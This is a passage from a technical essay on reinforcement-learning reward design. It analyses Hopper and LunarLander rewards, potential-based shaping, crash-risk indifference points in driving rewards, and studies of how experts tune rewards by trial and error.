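But termination isn't always necessary. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) removed it from the Gym version of Hopper and tested three algorithms over 30 training runs each. SAC and ALM achieved about the same returns as before, but MBPO struggled. This hopper presumably still earned the survival bonus only while upright, so lying down still lost it a point per step. In the 2021 experiment, the robot kept earning the bonus after it fell, and the episode continued. That could explain why the results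 differed, although the algorithms were also different.

Termination can affect behaviour even without a task reward. Voelcker and colleagues also tested DIAYN, an algorithm that learns a set of behaviours that a classifier can tell apart. In its original tests on the Gym hopper, where falling ends the episode, DIAYN learned a variety of dynamic movements. On the DeepMind Control Suite's hopper, where episodes don't end early, the robot simply moved into a pose and held it in nearly all the behaviours that Voelcker and colleagues displayed. Static poses are easy to tell apart, and without termination the robot can hold poses that would otherwise count as falls.

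### Multiplying standing by speed

The Control Suite's hopper has an extra joint at the waist, starts in a random configuration and always runs for 1,000 steps. Its reward also differs in form. Tassa and colleagues built most of the suite's rewards from a *tolerance function*, which turns a measurement into a score from 0 to 1. The score is 1 inside chosen bounds and falls outside them at a rate set by a *margin*, the distance from the bounds at which the score reaches a chosen value. With a margin of zero, the score drops straight to 0 outside the bounds.

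ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.utils.rewards.common*, from a robot-simulation library that adapted the function, includes a linear version:

score = 1 − (1 − s) · d / m

Here d is the distance outside the bounds, m is the margin and s is the score at the margin. The result never goes below 0.

The hopper has to keep its torso at least 0.6 metres above its foot and move at 2 metres per second or faster. ManiSkill's *mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.hopper* uses the same two targets in its port of the task. The standing score has no margin, so it is either 0 or 1. For speed, the hopper follows the same pattern as the suite's Walker, whose code *Intrinsically Motivated Self-supervised Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reprints: the margin is half the target speed, the score there is 0.5, and the fall-off is linear. For a target of 2 metres per second the margin is 1, so the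 speed score between 0 and 2 metres per second is

1 − 0.5 × (2 − v) = v / 2

The reward is the standing score multiplied by the speed score. Averaging the same two scores would give quite different results.

| Behaviour | Standing | Speed | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Slide along the floor at 2 m/s | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hop upright at 1 m/s | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
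| Hop upright at 2 m/s or faster | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Standing still earns 1,000 points in Gymnasium, about a quarter of the threshold, but earns nothing when the reward is a product. The product also gives no extra reward for going faster than 2 metres per second, whereas Gymnasium's reward keeps rising with speed.

Multiplying the standing and speed scores makes the early stages of learning harder, because the hopper earns a reward only when it is both upright and moving forward. The standing score has no margin, so raising the torso from 0.1 to 0.59 metres earns nothing. Once the hopper is upright, every small increase in forward speed raises the reward. The suite's Walker has an easier start because it keeps a sixth of its standing reward when it stands still, so it is rewarded for getting up before it can walk.

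Voelcker and colleagues describe the suite's hopper reward as effectively sparser than Gym's. In their experiments, SAC solved the Gym hopper but struggled with the suite's version. ALM and MBPO matched or beat SAC on the Gym hopper but earned no reward on the suite's. The suite's lack of a termination rule can't explain the whole difference, because SAC and ALM did about as well on the Gym hopper with termination removed as with it. The product in the suite's reward may have contributed, but so may the extra joint and the different starting positions. The task is learnable, since another algorithm, TD-MPC2, performs strongly on it.

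Multiplying reward terms can still leave the total score ambiguous. A return of 500 can mean hopping at 1 metre per second throughout, or hopping at 2 metres per second for half the episode and lying on the floor for the other half. Exploits of the reference rewards in HumanoidBench, a set of humanoid-robot tasks, show that multiplication doesn't prevent reward hacking either. Graded logic, which researchers have also tested on Hopper, can combine scores more strictly than an average does without simply multiplying them.

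Some designers have gone back to adding reward terms. MotrixLab's *Single-Leg Hopping Robot*, a third-party version of the suite's task, replaces the product with a sum of five rewards: standing, hopping speed, leg movement, knee extension and foot contact. A hopper that gets up but doesn't yet move forward can learn from this sum, but it can also earn reward by standing still.

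## LunarLander: rewarding progress, contact, fuel and landing

In LunarLander, a spacecraft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and has to land on a pad between two flags. The reward adds 100 points when the craft comes to rest and subtracts 100 for a crash, unlike Hopper's reward, which has no explicit penalty for falling. Until then, most of the reward measures progress, adding or subtracting points at each step according to how much the lander's situation has improved or worsened since the previous step.

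### The formula

The task's source file in Gym, *lunar_lander.py*, gives every state a score:

Φ = −100 · distance − 100 · speed − 100 · |angle| + 10 · (number of legs in contact)

Distance runs from the centre of the pad, and the angle is the tilt from upright in radians. A score of this kind is called a *potential*. The reward for a step from state s to state s′ is the change in potential minus a charge for fuel:

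r = Φ(s′) − Φ(s) − 0.3 · main − 0.03 · side

Here "main" and "side" are the power of the main and side engines, from 0 to 1. If the episode terminates, the code replaces the last step's reward with −100 if the body of the craft hits the ground or the craft drifts out of the side of the view, and with +100 if it comes to rest. An episode still running after 1,000 steps is truncated and keeps the ordinary reward on its last step.

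LunarLander has discrete and continuous versions. In the discrete version, the policy can do nothing, fire the main engine or fire one of the side engines, always at full power. In the continuous version, it sets the throttles, but a running engine always uses at least 50% power. The fuel penalty is proportional to engine power in both versions.

A craft that hovers for a full episode loses about 170 points to the fuel penalty. Gravity changes its vertical speed by 0.2 units per second at each step (the view is 20 units wide). A full-power step of the main engine adds about 0.35, calculated from the engine constants and the craft's size and density. The engine therefore has to fire on about 57% of steps to hold the craft up, for a penalty of 0.17 points per step. In the continuous version, a steady throttle of 57% incurs the same penalty.

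The table compares five behaviours for a lander that starts upright and at rest, 9.4 units above its landing height. According to a comment in the code, the built-in hand-written controller incurs a fuel penalty of about 30 points per landing. The other figures are approximate and undiscounted.

| Behaviour | Change in Φ | Fuel | Final reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hover at the starting height | 0 | −170 | none | −170 |
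| Fall freely and crash | −40 | 0 | −100 | −140 |
| Descend, then hover just above the pad | +140 | −170 | none | −30 |
| Land 5 units to the side of the pad's centre | +110 | −30 | +100 | +180 |
| Land on the pad's centre | +160 | −30 | +100 | +230 |

According to Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* documentation, an episode is solved at 200 points. A good landing earns more of its points from progress than from the +100 landing bonus.

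The random push at the start also affects the score. It can give the craft a speed of about 4 units per second in each direction, which lowers the starting potential by up to 97 points. The lander earns these points back when it slows down, so two equally good landings can score almost 100 points apart if one craft started faster. Comparing algorithms on the same set of starting conditions removes this noise.

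### Units and versions

Gymnasium's documentation lists the state's inconsistent units as a known bug in the task. The code divides each position by half the width or height of the view, but multiplies each velocity by that same length before dividing by 50. Because the potential uses these scaled numbers, the mismatch changes the relative weight of position and velocity.

| Quantity | Points per unit, horizontal | Points per unit, vertical |
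|---|---|---|
| Distance from the pad | 10 | 15 |
| Speed (units per second) | 20 | 13.3 |

A unit of height counts 1.5 times as much as a unit of sideways distance, and a unit of vertical speed counts two thirds as much as a unit of sideways speed. Nothing in the documentation indicates that these differences were intentional. Each degree of tilt lowers the potential by 1.75 points. Angular velocity, which has yet another scaling, isn't part of the potential.

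The fuel penalty is small by comparison. One full-power step of the main engine subtracts 0.3 points, and if the craft is falling straight down, it reduces speed by an amount worth about 4.7 points. Gravity cancels more than half of that gain during the same step, but the remainder is still several times the fuel penalty.

The reward has also changed between versions. According to the version history, version 1 added the leg contacts to the observation, introduced the 10 points for each contact, made the initial push harder and "renormalized" the reward to 200, presumably so that a good landing scores about 200. If the renormalisation only multiplied every reward by a constant, it did not change the best policy, but the new contact term did. Version 2 began to "count energy spent", so fuel use apparently had no penalty before that. The history lists no change to the reward formula in version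 3, which fixed the wind and some non-repeatable behaviour in the simulator and widened the stated limits of the observations.

### Why bouncing on the legs earns nothing

If the lander earned 10 points each time it touched the ground and lost none for lifting off, it could collect points by bouncing. The code prevents this by including contact in the potential. According to a comment in the code, "if you lose contact again after landing, you get negative reward".

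If one leg touches down, lifts off and touches down again, the contact term contributes +10, −10 and +10, for the same total of 10 points as touching down once. Every part of the potential cancels in this way. If the lander flies a loop and returns to an earlier state s, the changes in Φ add up to Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0, leaving only the fuel penalty.

Without the cancellation, an agent can collect reward by going in circles. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle rider to reach a goal. They rewarded the rider for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise driving away, so it learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting reward on the half of each lap that led towards the goal.

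### The policy-invariance theorem

The bicycle rider's bonus is a shaping term that changes which behaviour scores best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that never does this. Take any potential Φ that depends only on the state, and add to the reward of each step

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Every policy that is optimal with this addition is also optimal without it, and the reverse holds too. This is *potential-based shaping*.

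The proof is short if one writes out the return. Over N steps, the discounted shaping terms are

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + …

Every potential except the first and last appears twice with opposite signs, so these terms cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) derives the total as γᴺΦ_N − Φ₀. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so Φ₀ shifts every policy's return by the same amount. If the episode never ends and Φ is bounded, γᴺΦ_N approaches zero.

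When an episode ends, the term γᴺΦ_N remains and can favour one ending over another. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits Grześ (2017) with the solution of setting the potential of every terminal state to zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) also applies this to training episodes cut off by a time limit.

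Conversely, no other form of shaping can guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same without assumptions about the task's dynamics and its original reward. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) states the guarantee for a potential that stays fixed during training, as LunarLander's does. According to Müller and Kudenko, the guarantee also holds if the potential changes over time.

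### What the missing discount factor does

LunarLander adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, without multiplying Φ(s′) by γ. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, call this term potential-based shaping, but it has the theorem's form only if γ = 1, and most learners train with a γ below 1. For such cases, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes of its own rewards that policy invariance is not guaranteed without the discount correction.

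How far LunarLander departs from the theorem is easy to work out, because its term splits into two parts:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracket is proper potential-based shaping and cancels as before. The second part doesn't cancel. Over N steps, the discounted total is

−Φ₀ + γᴺΦ_N + (1 − γ)(Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + γ²Φ₃ + … + γᴺ⁻¹Φ_N)

So apart from the two end terms, LunarLander gives the learner a fraction 1 − γ of the potential at every step. With γ = 0.99 that fraction is one hundredth, which turns the weights of 100 into 1:

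−distance − speed − |angle| + 0.1 · (number of legs in contact)

This looks much like the reward in Pendulum or Reacher, a running penalty for being away from the goal. It rewards the lander for being close, slow and upright as early as possible. With γ = 0.999 the running penalty is a tenth as large, so the discount factor changes how much the learner gains by reaching that state sooner.

A lander that hovers at its starting height shows the effect most clearly. Its potential doesn't change, so it earns no shaping reward and loses only 0.17 points per step for fuel. But it still has about 160 points of progress to earn, and each step of delay reduces their discounted value by 1%, or 1.6 points. Delay therefore reduces the learner's return by roughly nine times as much as fuel does. Under proper potential-based shaping, postponing the descent would not change the discounted total from shaping.

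Discounting also means that the reward for a leg touching down and the penalty for it lifting off no longer cancel exactly. Touching down earns 10 points, and lifting off 50 steps later loses only 0.99⁵⁰ × 10 ≈ 6.1, for a net gain of 3.9. Bouncing still can't earn more than standing, because a leg that stays down keeps all 10 points.

Putting the γ back would have a drawback during training. Müller and Kudenko show that with a negative potential, proper shaping gives a positive reward for small moves in the wrong direction. Standing still at Φ = −141, the potential at the starting height, would earn 0.99 × (−141) + 141 = 1.41 points per step, eight times the fuel penalty for hovering. Later steps cancel these points, so the best policy is unaffected, but a learner that hasn't yet discovered those steps could easily mistake hovering for a good strategy. LunarLander's version gives up the guarantee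 that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but it rewards progress, penalizes retreat and gives zero for standing still.

### Why the pad matters at all

The craft earns the +100 for coming to rest, on or off the pad, as the current documentation states. The code checks only whether the physics engine has put the craft to sleep, which it does when a body has stopped moving. This rule is easy to misread, and *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction* (2022) describes the +100 as a reward for landing on the pad. Gym's older description called the ±100 an "additional" reward, although the code replaced the last step's reward with it. Gymnasium's page now states the replacement explicitly.

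The preference for the pad comes from the shaping, and it survives because the last step breaks the theorem's rules. If an episode terminates after T steps, only the first T − 1 steps include a change in potential. Writing Φ_last for the potential just before the final step, the end of the episode contributes

γᵀ⁻¹(Φ_last ± 100)

in addition to the running term. With zero potential at the end, as the theorem requires, the final step would subtract Φ_last and cancel it. LunarLander discards the shaping on that step, so Φ_last stays in the return even if γ = 1.

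Φ_last is about +20 when the lander comes to rest at the centre of the pad with both legs down, and about −30 when it lands the same way five units to the side, on level ground at the same height. This explains the 50-point difference between the two landings in the table. The pad extends 2 units either side of its centre, so landing at its edge scores 20 points less than landing at the centre.

If the designer had followed the theorem exactly, the shaping terms would not affect which policy is best. Only the fuel penalty and the ±100 terminal reward would matter, and the best policy would land wherever it could use the least fuel. The shaping terms are part of the goal here, because only they reward landing on the pad, which is the task's main requirement.

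Because of the same remainder, a learner that can't yet land earns more for slower, more upright crashes. A craft in free fall hits the ground at about 14 units per second, where the speed term alone is −180. One that descends gently and tips over may have a Φ_last of about −20. Both then receive −100 for crashing, but the second scores about 160 points more before fuel penalties.

### Hover or land

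Should a lander that has reached the pad attempt to touch down, or hover until time runs out? Leave out shaping and discounting for the moment, and let p be the probability of a crash. An attempt earns 100 with probability 1 − p and −100 with probability p, which averages 100 − 200p. Hovering earns −F, where F is the fuel it uses beyond what the landing would use. Landing is worth trying if

100 − 200p > −F, or p < (100 + F) / 200

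| Extra steps of hovering | F | Landing is worth trying if the crash probability is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 17 | 59% |
| 300 | 51 | 76% |
| 583 or more | 100 or more | 100% |

With nearly 600 steps left, even a guaranteed crash scores better than hovering to the end. A lander that can't land therefore scores better by crashing early, which saves fuel.

Discounting greatly reduces the penalty for long hovering. With γ = 0.99, hovering for ever loses only 0.17 / 0.01 ≈ 17 points. The lander burns fuel at about the same average rate when descending as when hovering, so attempting a landing is better if 100 − 200p is greater than −17. The threshold for p is therefore 59%, however long the descent takes. This applies to an algorithm that treats the time limit as an interruption. With γ = 0.999, endless hovering loses about 170 points, and any attempt is worthwhile again.

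Adding the shaping back makes little difference just above the pad, where only the 20 points for leg contact are left to gain. If a crash earns none of those points, the threshold without fuel penalties rises from 50% to 120/220, or about 55%. Higher up, shaping favours the attempt much more strongly. From the starting height, a slow descent that ends with the craft tipping over gains about 120 points before the 100-point crash penalty.

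Few people would attempt to land a real spacecraft with a 59% chance of destroying it, but the weights favor landing at any risk below that because they make a crash exactly as bad as a landing is good. With a crash penalty of C, the threshold becomes (100 + F) / (100 + C). If fuel were free (F = 0), a designer would need C = 900 to make the lander hold off at any risk above 10%. The same kind of indifference point is used to check the risk tolerance of rewards for self-driving cars.

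*SALSA-RL* (2025) changes much of the reward formula to make hovering the goal. It removes the bonuses for leg contact and landing, and gives −300 for crashing, leaving the view or touching the ground. It also moves the target point slightly above the surface and adds 0.2 points for each step survived, while keeping the fuel penalties. If the engine and gravity are unchanged, hovering incurs a fuel penalty of about 0.17 per step, so the net reward is only about 0.03. With a survival bonus of 0.1, the net reward would be negative, and only the −300 penalty would give the craft a reason to stay in the air.

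*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), which includes a user study on LunarLander, describes the aim of the standard task as landing quickly and smoothly without excessive hovering. It defines the reward as a weighted sum of eight features, several of which are changes from one step to the next.

A fuel term can also encourage the craft to end the episode early to save fuel. *Lunar Lander with Continuous Control*, from the small learning library RLAI, replaces the formula with a simpler one that rewards leftover fuel, and reports that the craft may fly straight out of bounds if this reward is unconditional. It therefore rewards remaining fuel only if the craft ends in a good state. In the original formula, the −100 for leaving the view discourages flying out of bounds, although it is smaller than the fuel penalty for hovering for a full episode.

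### What trained landers respond to

Learners don't always find the best policy described by the arithmetic. Yang (2026), in *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"*, trained several standard algorithms ten times each on the default reward and counted an episode as a success if the craft ended at rest.

| Algorithm | Success without wind | Success with wind |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 98.8% | 81.2% |
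| DQN | 57.2% | 25.2% |
| SAC, adapted to discrete actions | 0% | 0% |

PPO's result suggests that an agent can learn to land from this reward. The other two received the same reward, so their failures have more to do with the algorithms or their settings. DQN also trained for half as many steps as PPO. Runs of the same algorithm differed widely, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points for DQN without wind and 26 for PPO with wind. Yang's measure doesn't record where the craft came to rest, so a landing far from the pad counts as a success.

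In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) had the learner predict the future total of each reward term separately, then measured how much its choice of action would shift if they removed one term. Early in training, the crash penalty had a large influence and the landing reward hardly any, which makes sense for a learner that has rarely landed. The crash penalty's influence then declined. Position, speed and angle stayed influential throughout, which MacGlashan and colleagues read as a possible over-reliance on shaping. Another reading is that they stayed influential because they are the only terms that indicate where to land.

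Smolyanskiy and Shock found a similar dependence in a planner that uses a learned model of the task to predict what will happen. When predicting 25 steps ahead, the model gave logged crashes a reward of only −7 to −10 instead of −100. The planner therefore relied mostly on the shaping terms and descended slowly and straight. This worked well on average in many of their training runs, but in others performance collapsed late in training, and none of their measurements on logged data predicted which runs would collapse.

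### Is the reward non-Markovian?

A reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Standard algorithms assume a Markovian reward. In *Closing the Intent-to-Behavior Gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025) rewrite the LunarLander task in graded logic. They call its original reward non-Markovian, arguing that it combines several components of the state's history, which makes future reward harder to estimate.

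On every step except the last, the reward is Markovian, because the change in potential depends only on s and s′ and the fuel penalty depends only on the action. The code stores Φ(s) from the previous step, which may have prompted the claim to the contrary, but Φ(s) can be computed from the eight numbers in the previous observation.

Smolyanskiy and Shock tested this with data from human pilots. Neural networks given only the current observation and action explained 29% of the variance in reward. Adding the next observation and removing the terminal steps raised the figure to 97%. The experiment made both changes together, so it doesn't separate their effects, but the networks reached 97% without information from earlier steps. For Reacher, the current observation and action alone explained 99.98% of the variance.

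The claim is stronger for the final reward, which depends on whether the body of the craft has hit the ground and whether the physics engine has put it to sleep. The observation includes neither. MacGlashan and colleagues found that their learner's predictions of the landing reward were wrong near the end of otherwise successful episodes, because the simulator gives the +100 many steps after touchdown. During that delay, all eight numbers in the observation stay constant, so they don't indicate whether the reward is one step away or twenty. The predictions improved markedly when they added a timer that counts the steps since the craft stopped moving.

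The +100 reward is therefore Markovian in the simulator's full state but not in the learner's observations. This matters little if the policy has learned to switch off its engines and wait, but more if it keeps firing them, because each firing wakes the craft in the physics engine and delays the reward. RLAI's trained lander tended not to shut down fully after landing, though it was trained with a different reward.

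*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) uses a variant of the task in which the reward depends on history. The craft earns reward for standing on the pad for up to 50 steps, and after that for taking off again and hovering in a target zone. The same position in the air earns different rewards depending on whether the craft has already completed its time on the pad, so the learner needs a counter to know what to do next. In the standard task, a counter only helps the learner predict an upcoming reward more accurately.

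## How designers tune weights: a survey of driving rewards and a study of experts

Designers mostly find weights like LunarLander's by trial and error. They write a reward function, train a policy on it, watch what the policy does, change a weight and train again, until the behaviour looks right. Each round takes a full training run. They usually judge the result by eye or by a separate measure of success, because scores from different reward functions aren't comparable.

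### Where the figure of 92% comes from

The often-repeated figure that 92% of experts design rewards by trial and error comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 24 practitioners from the AI research divisions of two large companies and from two US universities. Participants had to have designed a reward function in the past year. When asked about their most recent reward, 22 of them answered yes to "Did you use trial-and-error to refine your reward function?"

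The figure therefore counts everyone who used some trial and error on one recent reward, including people who also used other methods. Respondents could give several answers about how they wrote the first version. Fifteen had started from somebody else's reward function, 15 from intuition about how the agent would learn and 10 from a performance objective. The sample is also small. Even if the 24 respondents had been chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 74% to 98%.

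Eighteen respondents judged their rewards by watching the trained policy, and only two by scoring example trajectories, which requires no training. Seven had changed the reward to close a loophole the agent was exploiting, but 13 had changed it because learning had stalled at poor performance. Much of the tuning was therefore meant to help the algorithm learn.

### Nineteen papers on learned driving

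In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that apply reinforcement learning to driving. They included every such paper they found at top robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from respected venues that specialise in driving. They arbitrarily picked ten of the 19, which they called focus papers, and tried to reconstruct the whole reward function for each, mostly by writing to the papers' authors.

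Thirteen of the 19 rewards clearly contained shaping terms, and two more arguably did. Some terms penalised changing lanes, for example, and others rewarded overtaking. Staying in lane and overtaking often go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also applies when a car changes lanes to move away from a pedestrian. Eight of the 13 rewards came from focus papers, and none of those eight papers separated the shaping terms from the true objective or discussed whether shaping would change the best policy.

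For eight of the 19 focus papers, the researchers described how they had designed their rewards. In all eight cases, they wrote a linear reward function and then adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. Booth and colleagues cite this result as covering all the surveyed papers, but it covers only these eight.

### Eight sanity checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four reveals a flaw, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

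| Check | Sign of trouble | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Terms hint at how to behave, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | Penalty for changing lanes |
| 2. Preference order | An outcome that people agree is worse scores higher | A crash outscores staying parked |
| 3. Indifference point | The reward favours risks that people would refuse | Driving outscores parking despite a high crash risk |
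| 4. Learnable loophole | Trained policies repeat a bad habit that scores well | A racing car stays in the middle of the track instead of taking the fastest line |
| 5. Missing attribute | An outcome that matters has no term | Passenger comfort |
| 6. Redundant attribute | Two terms measure the same outcome | Collision penalty and repair costs |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designer changed the reward to improve an agent's results | Weights adjusted until the car drives well |
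| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits the reward, discount factor, ending rules or step length | Nine of the ten focus papers |

The second and third checks need only arithmetic. CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, came with the reward

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Each Δ is the change since the last step in metres travelled along the route (d), speed in km/h (v), collision damage from 0 to 1 (c), and the share of the car that overlaps the pavement (s) or the other lane (o). Knox and colleagues compared three trips on a 1 km route, without discounting.

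| Trip | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the destination | 1,000 + 3 | 1,003 |
| Crash halfway at 60 km/h, in the other lane | 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 | 501 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 |

Crashing scores 501 points more than staying parked. At this exchange rate, total collision damage subtracts as much as 0.02 millimetres of travel adds. The calculation was possible for nine of the ten focus papers, and in seven of them the crash outscored the parked car. (One of the seven was for a racing video game, where crashing matters less.)

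The two remaining rewards put the trips in the right order, so the question is how much risk they accept. Let p be the probability of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked score the same on average:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Here G is the return of each trip. Solving for p gives the *indifference point*:

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

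One of the two rewards is for crossing intersections, and the other belongs to LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds.

| Reward | Crash | Parked | Success | p | Acceptable crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.835 | 16.5% per trip |
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 0.962 | 3.8% per trip |

(Knox and colleagues print −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, which omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Their value of p includes it.)

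The trips are only about 20 and 40 metres long, so these risks amount to one collision every 0.11 km and 1.02 km respectively. Knox and colleagues estimate that even under LeTS-Drive's reward, a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 would score higher by driving than by parking. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because intersections and crowds are more dangerous per kilometre than an average road, but that is unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

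By the same equation, CARLA's crash penalty would have to be about a million points for the reward to favour driving only if fewer than one trip in 1,000 ends in a crash. That is as much as the reward gives for 1,000 km of travel.

Such a penalty can prevent a policy from learning to drive, because an untrained policy crashes constantly and may soon learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

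### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Tuning can also fit a reward to the algorithm the designer is using. Booth and colleagues tested this in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. In each of 200 steps, the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can't eat while thirsty, and it becomes thirsty again with a probability of 10% per step. The true objective is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry.

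The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]

The true objective is therefore [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues tried nine values for each number and dropped combinations that obviously favoured drinking for ever, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained agents on each with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate (how far each new experience shifts the estimates) and trained again. Each agent's score was the true objective summed over all of training, so it also depended on how quickly the agent learned.

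To compare the results, they ranked the rewards under each setting and calculated *Kendall's tau*, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| What changed | Reward functions | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
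| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| Four other pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.07 means that a reward that beats another at a discount factor of 0.99 also beats it at 0.8 only about 54% of the time. The comparisons between algorithms used 107 handwritten rewards and added three neural-network methods, PPO, A2C and DDQN.

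The same reward function could also give very different results depending on the discount factor or the algorithm. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents averaged about 6 well-fed steps per episode at a discount factor of 0.99 and 47 at 0.8, over 1,000 training runs each. With [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN at first averaged 46 well-fed steps and A2C almost none. In 30 new runs the gap shrank to about 28 against 3, as expected, since this reward had been picked as the most extreme case.

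Noise probably makes the correlations look somewhat worse than they are. Each average came from only ten training runs, so two repeats of the same experiment would have ranked the rewards differently.

Some rewards also worked well in several settings. The best reward at a discount factor of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. In retests, it did about as well as the reward that had originally ranked first at 0.5, and better than the one that had ranked first at 0.8. It equals the true objective multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05 per step, which leaves the best policy unchanged because all episodes are equally long. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the true objective. At the higher learning rate, however, [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] clearly beat [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], even though it is further from the true objective.

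### Watching people design rewards

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people, a different group from the 24 survey respondents, design rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They came from four US universities, and most were PhD students, but seven were advanced undergraduates. Anyone who had passed a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth counted as an expert.

Each session lasted an hour. Participants chose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents and thought aloud as they worked. After 55 minutes they submitted their best combination, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 participants worked on a 6 × 6 grid. They struggled, so the other 18 got a 4 × 4 grid.

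Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. All but one added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true objective alone.

Sixteen of the 30 experts (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy directly, so a weak learning algorithm can't explain the errors. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid, but with opposite corners only 14 were. A designer who tested a reward only with adjacent corners could easily have missed the error.

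The study's other main finding is that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their rewards. These 22 had each tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout. Booth and colleagues retrained every reward each person had tried, using standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN. They counted the final choice as overfitted if an earlier attempt beat it by more than 20,000 points (four well-fed steps per episode) with any of the three algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that averaged 28 well-fed steps with DDQN and submitted one that averaged 0.2.

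This definition is generous, because an earlier reward needed to do better with only one of the three algorithms. When Booth and colleagues averaged over all three, the figure fell to 11 of 24, or 46%. Neither test used the participant's own algorithm and settings, so neither shows whether a reward suited one set-up or was just a poor choice. The experiments with thousands of rewards are better evidence of overfitting.

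### Judging steps instead of returns

The transcripts suggest why so many rewards were invalid. Most participants (83%) ranked the four states by how good each seemed and assigned numbers in that order. One reasoned that having neither hunger nor thirst was best (1), that having both was worst (−1), and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, and so gave hunger alone 0.3 and thirst alone −0.35.

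Each number looks sensible by itself, but the learner maximises their sum. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 at every step, or 60 points per episode, and never eats. Suppose the food is nine steps away, as in the hardest 4 × 4 layout. A trip there earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way and 1 for each of k steps of eating. Once the agent becomes thirsty, it loses about 9 on the way back. Drinking for the same 18 + k steps would have earned 5.4 + 0.3k, so the trip is better only if

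2.7 + k − 9 > 5.4 + 0.3k

which requires k to be at least 17. Thirst returns after about ten steps on average, and often before the agent even reaches the food. The best policy is therefore to drink for ever.

Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for that state. With food and water in opposite corners, the best policy under that reward was to stay at the water.

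### What this means for benchmark rewards

A designer who tunes by watching one algorithm keeps whatever helps that algorithm, including corrections for its weaknesses. For example, a survival bonus helped TD3 learn to walk, but random search did well without one. The size of the rewards can also interact with the learning rate, and the discount factor determines how much a distant goal counts relative to a nearby subgoal. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers train longer on the final reward than on the trial versions, which gives the policy time to learn behaviour that never appeared during tuning.

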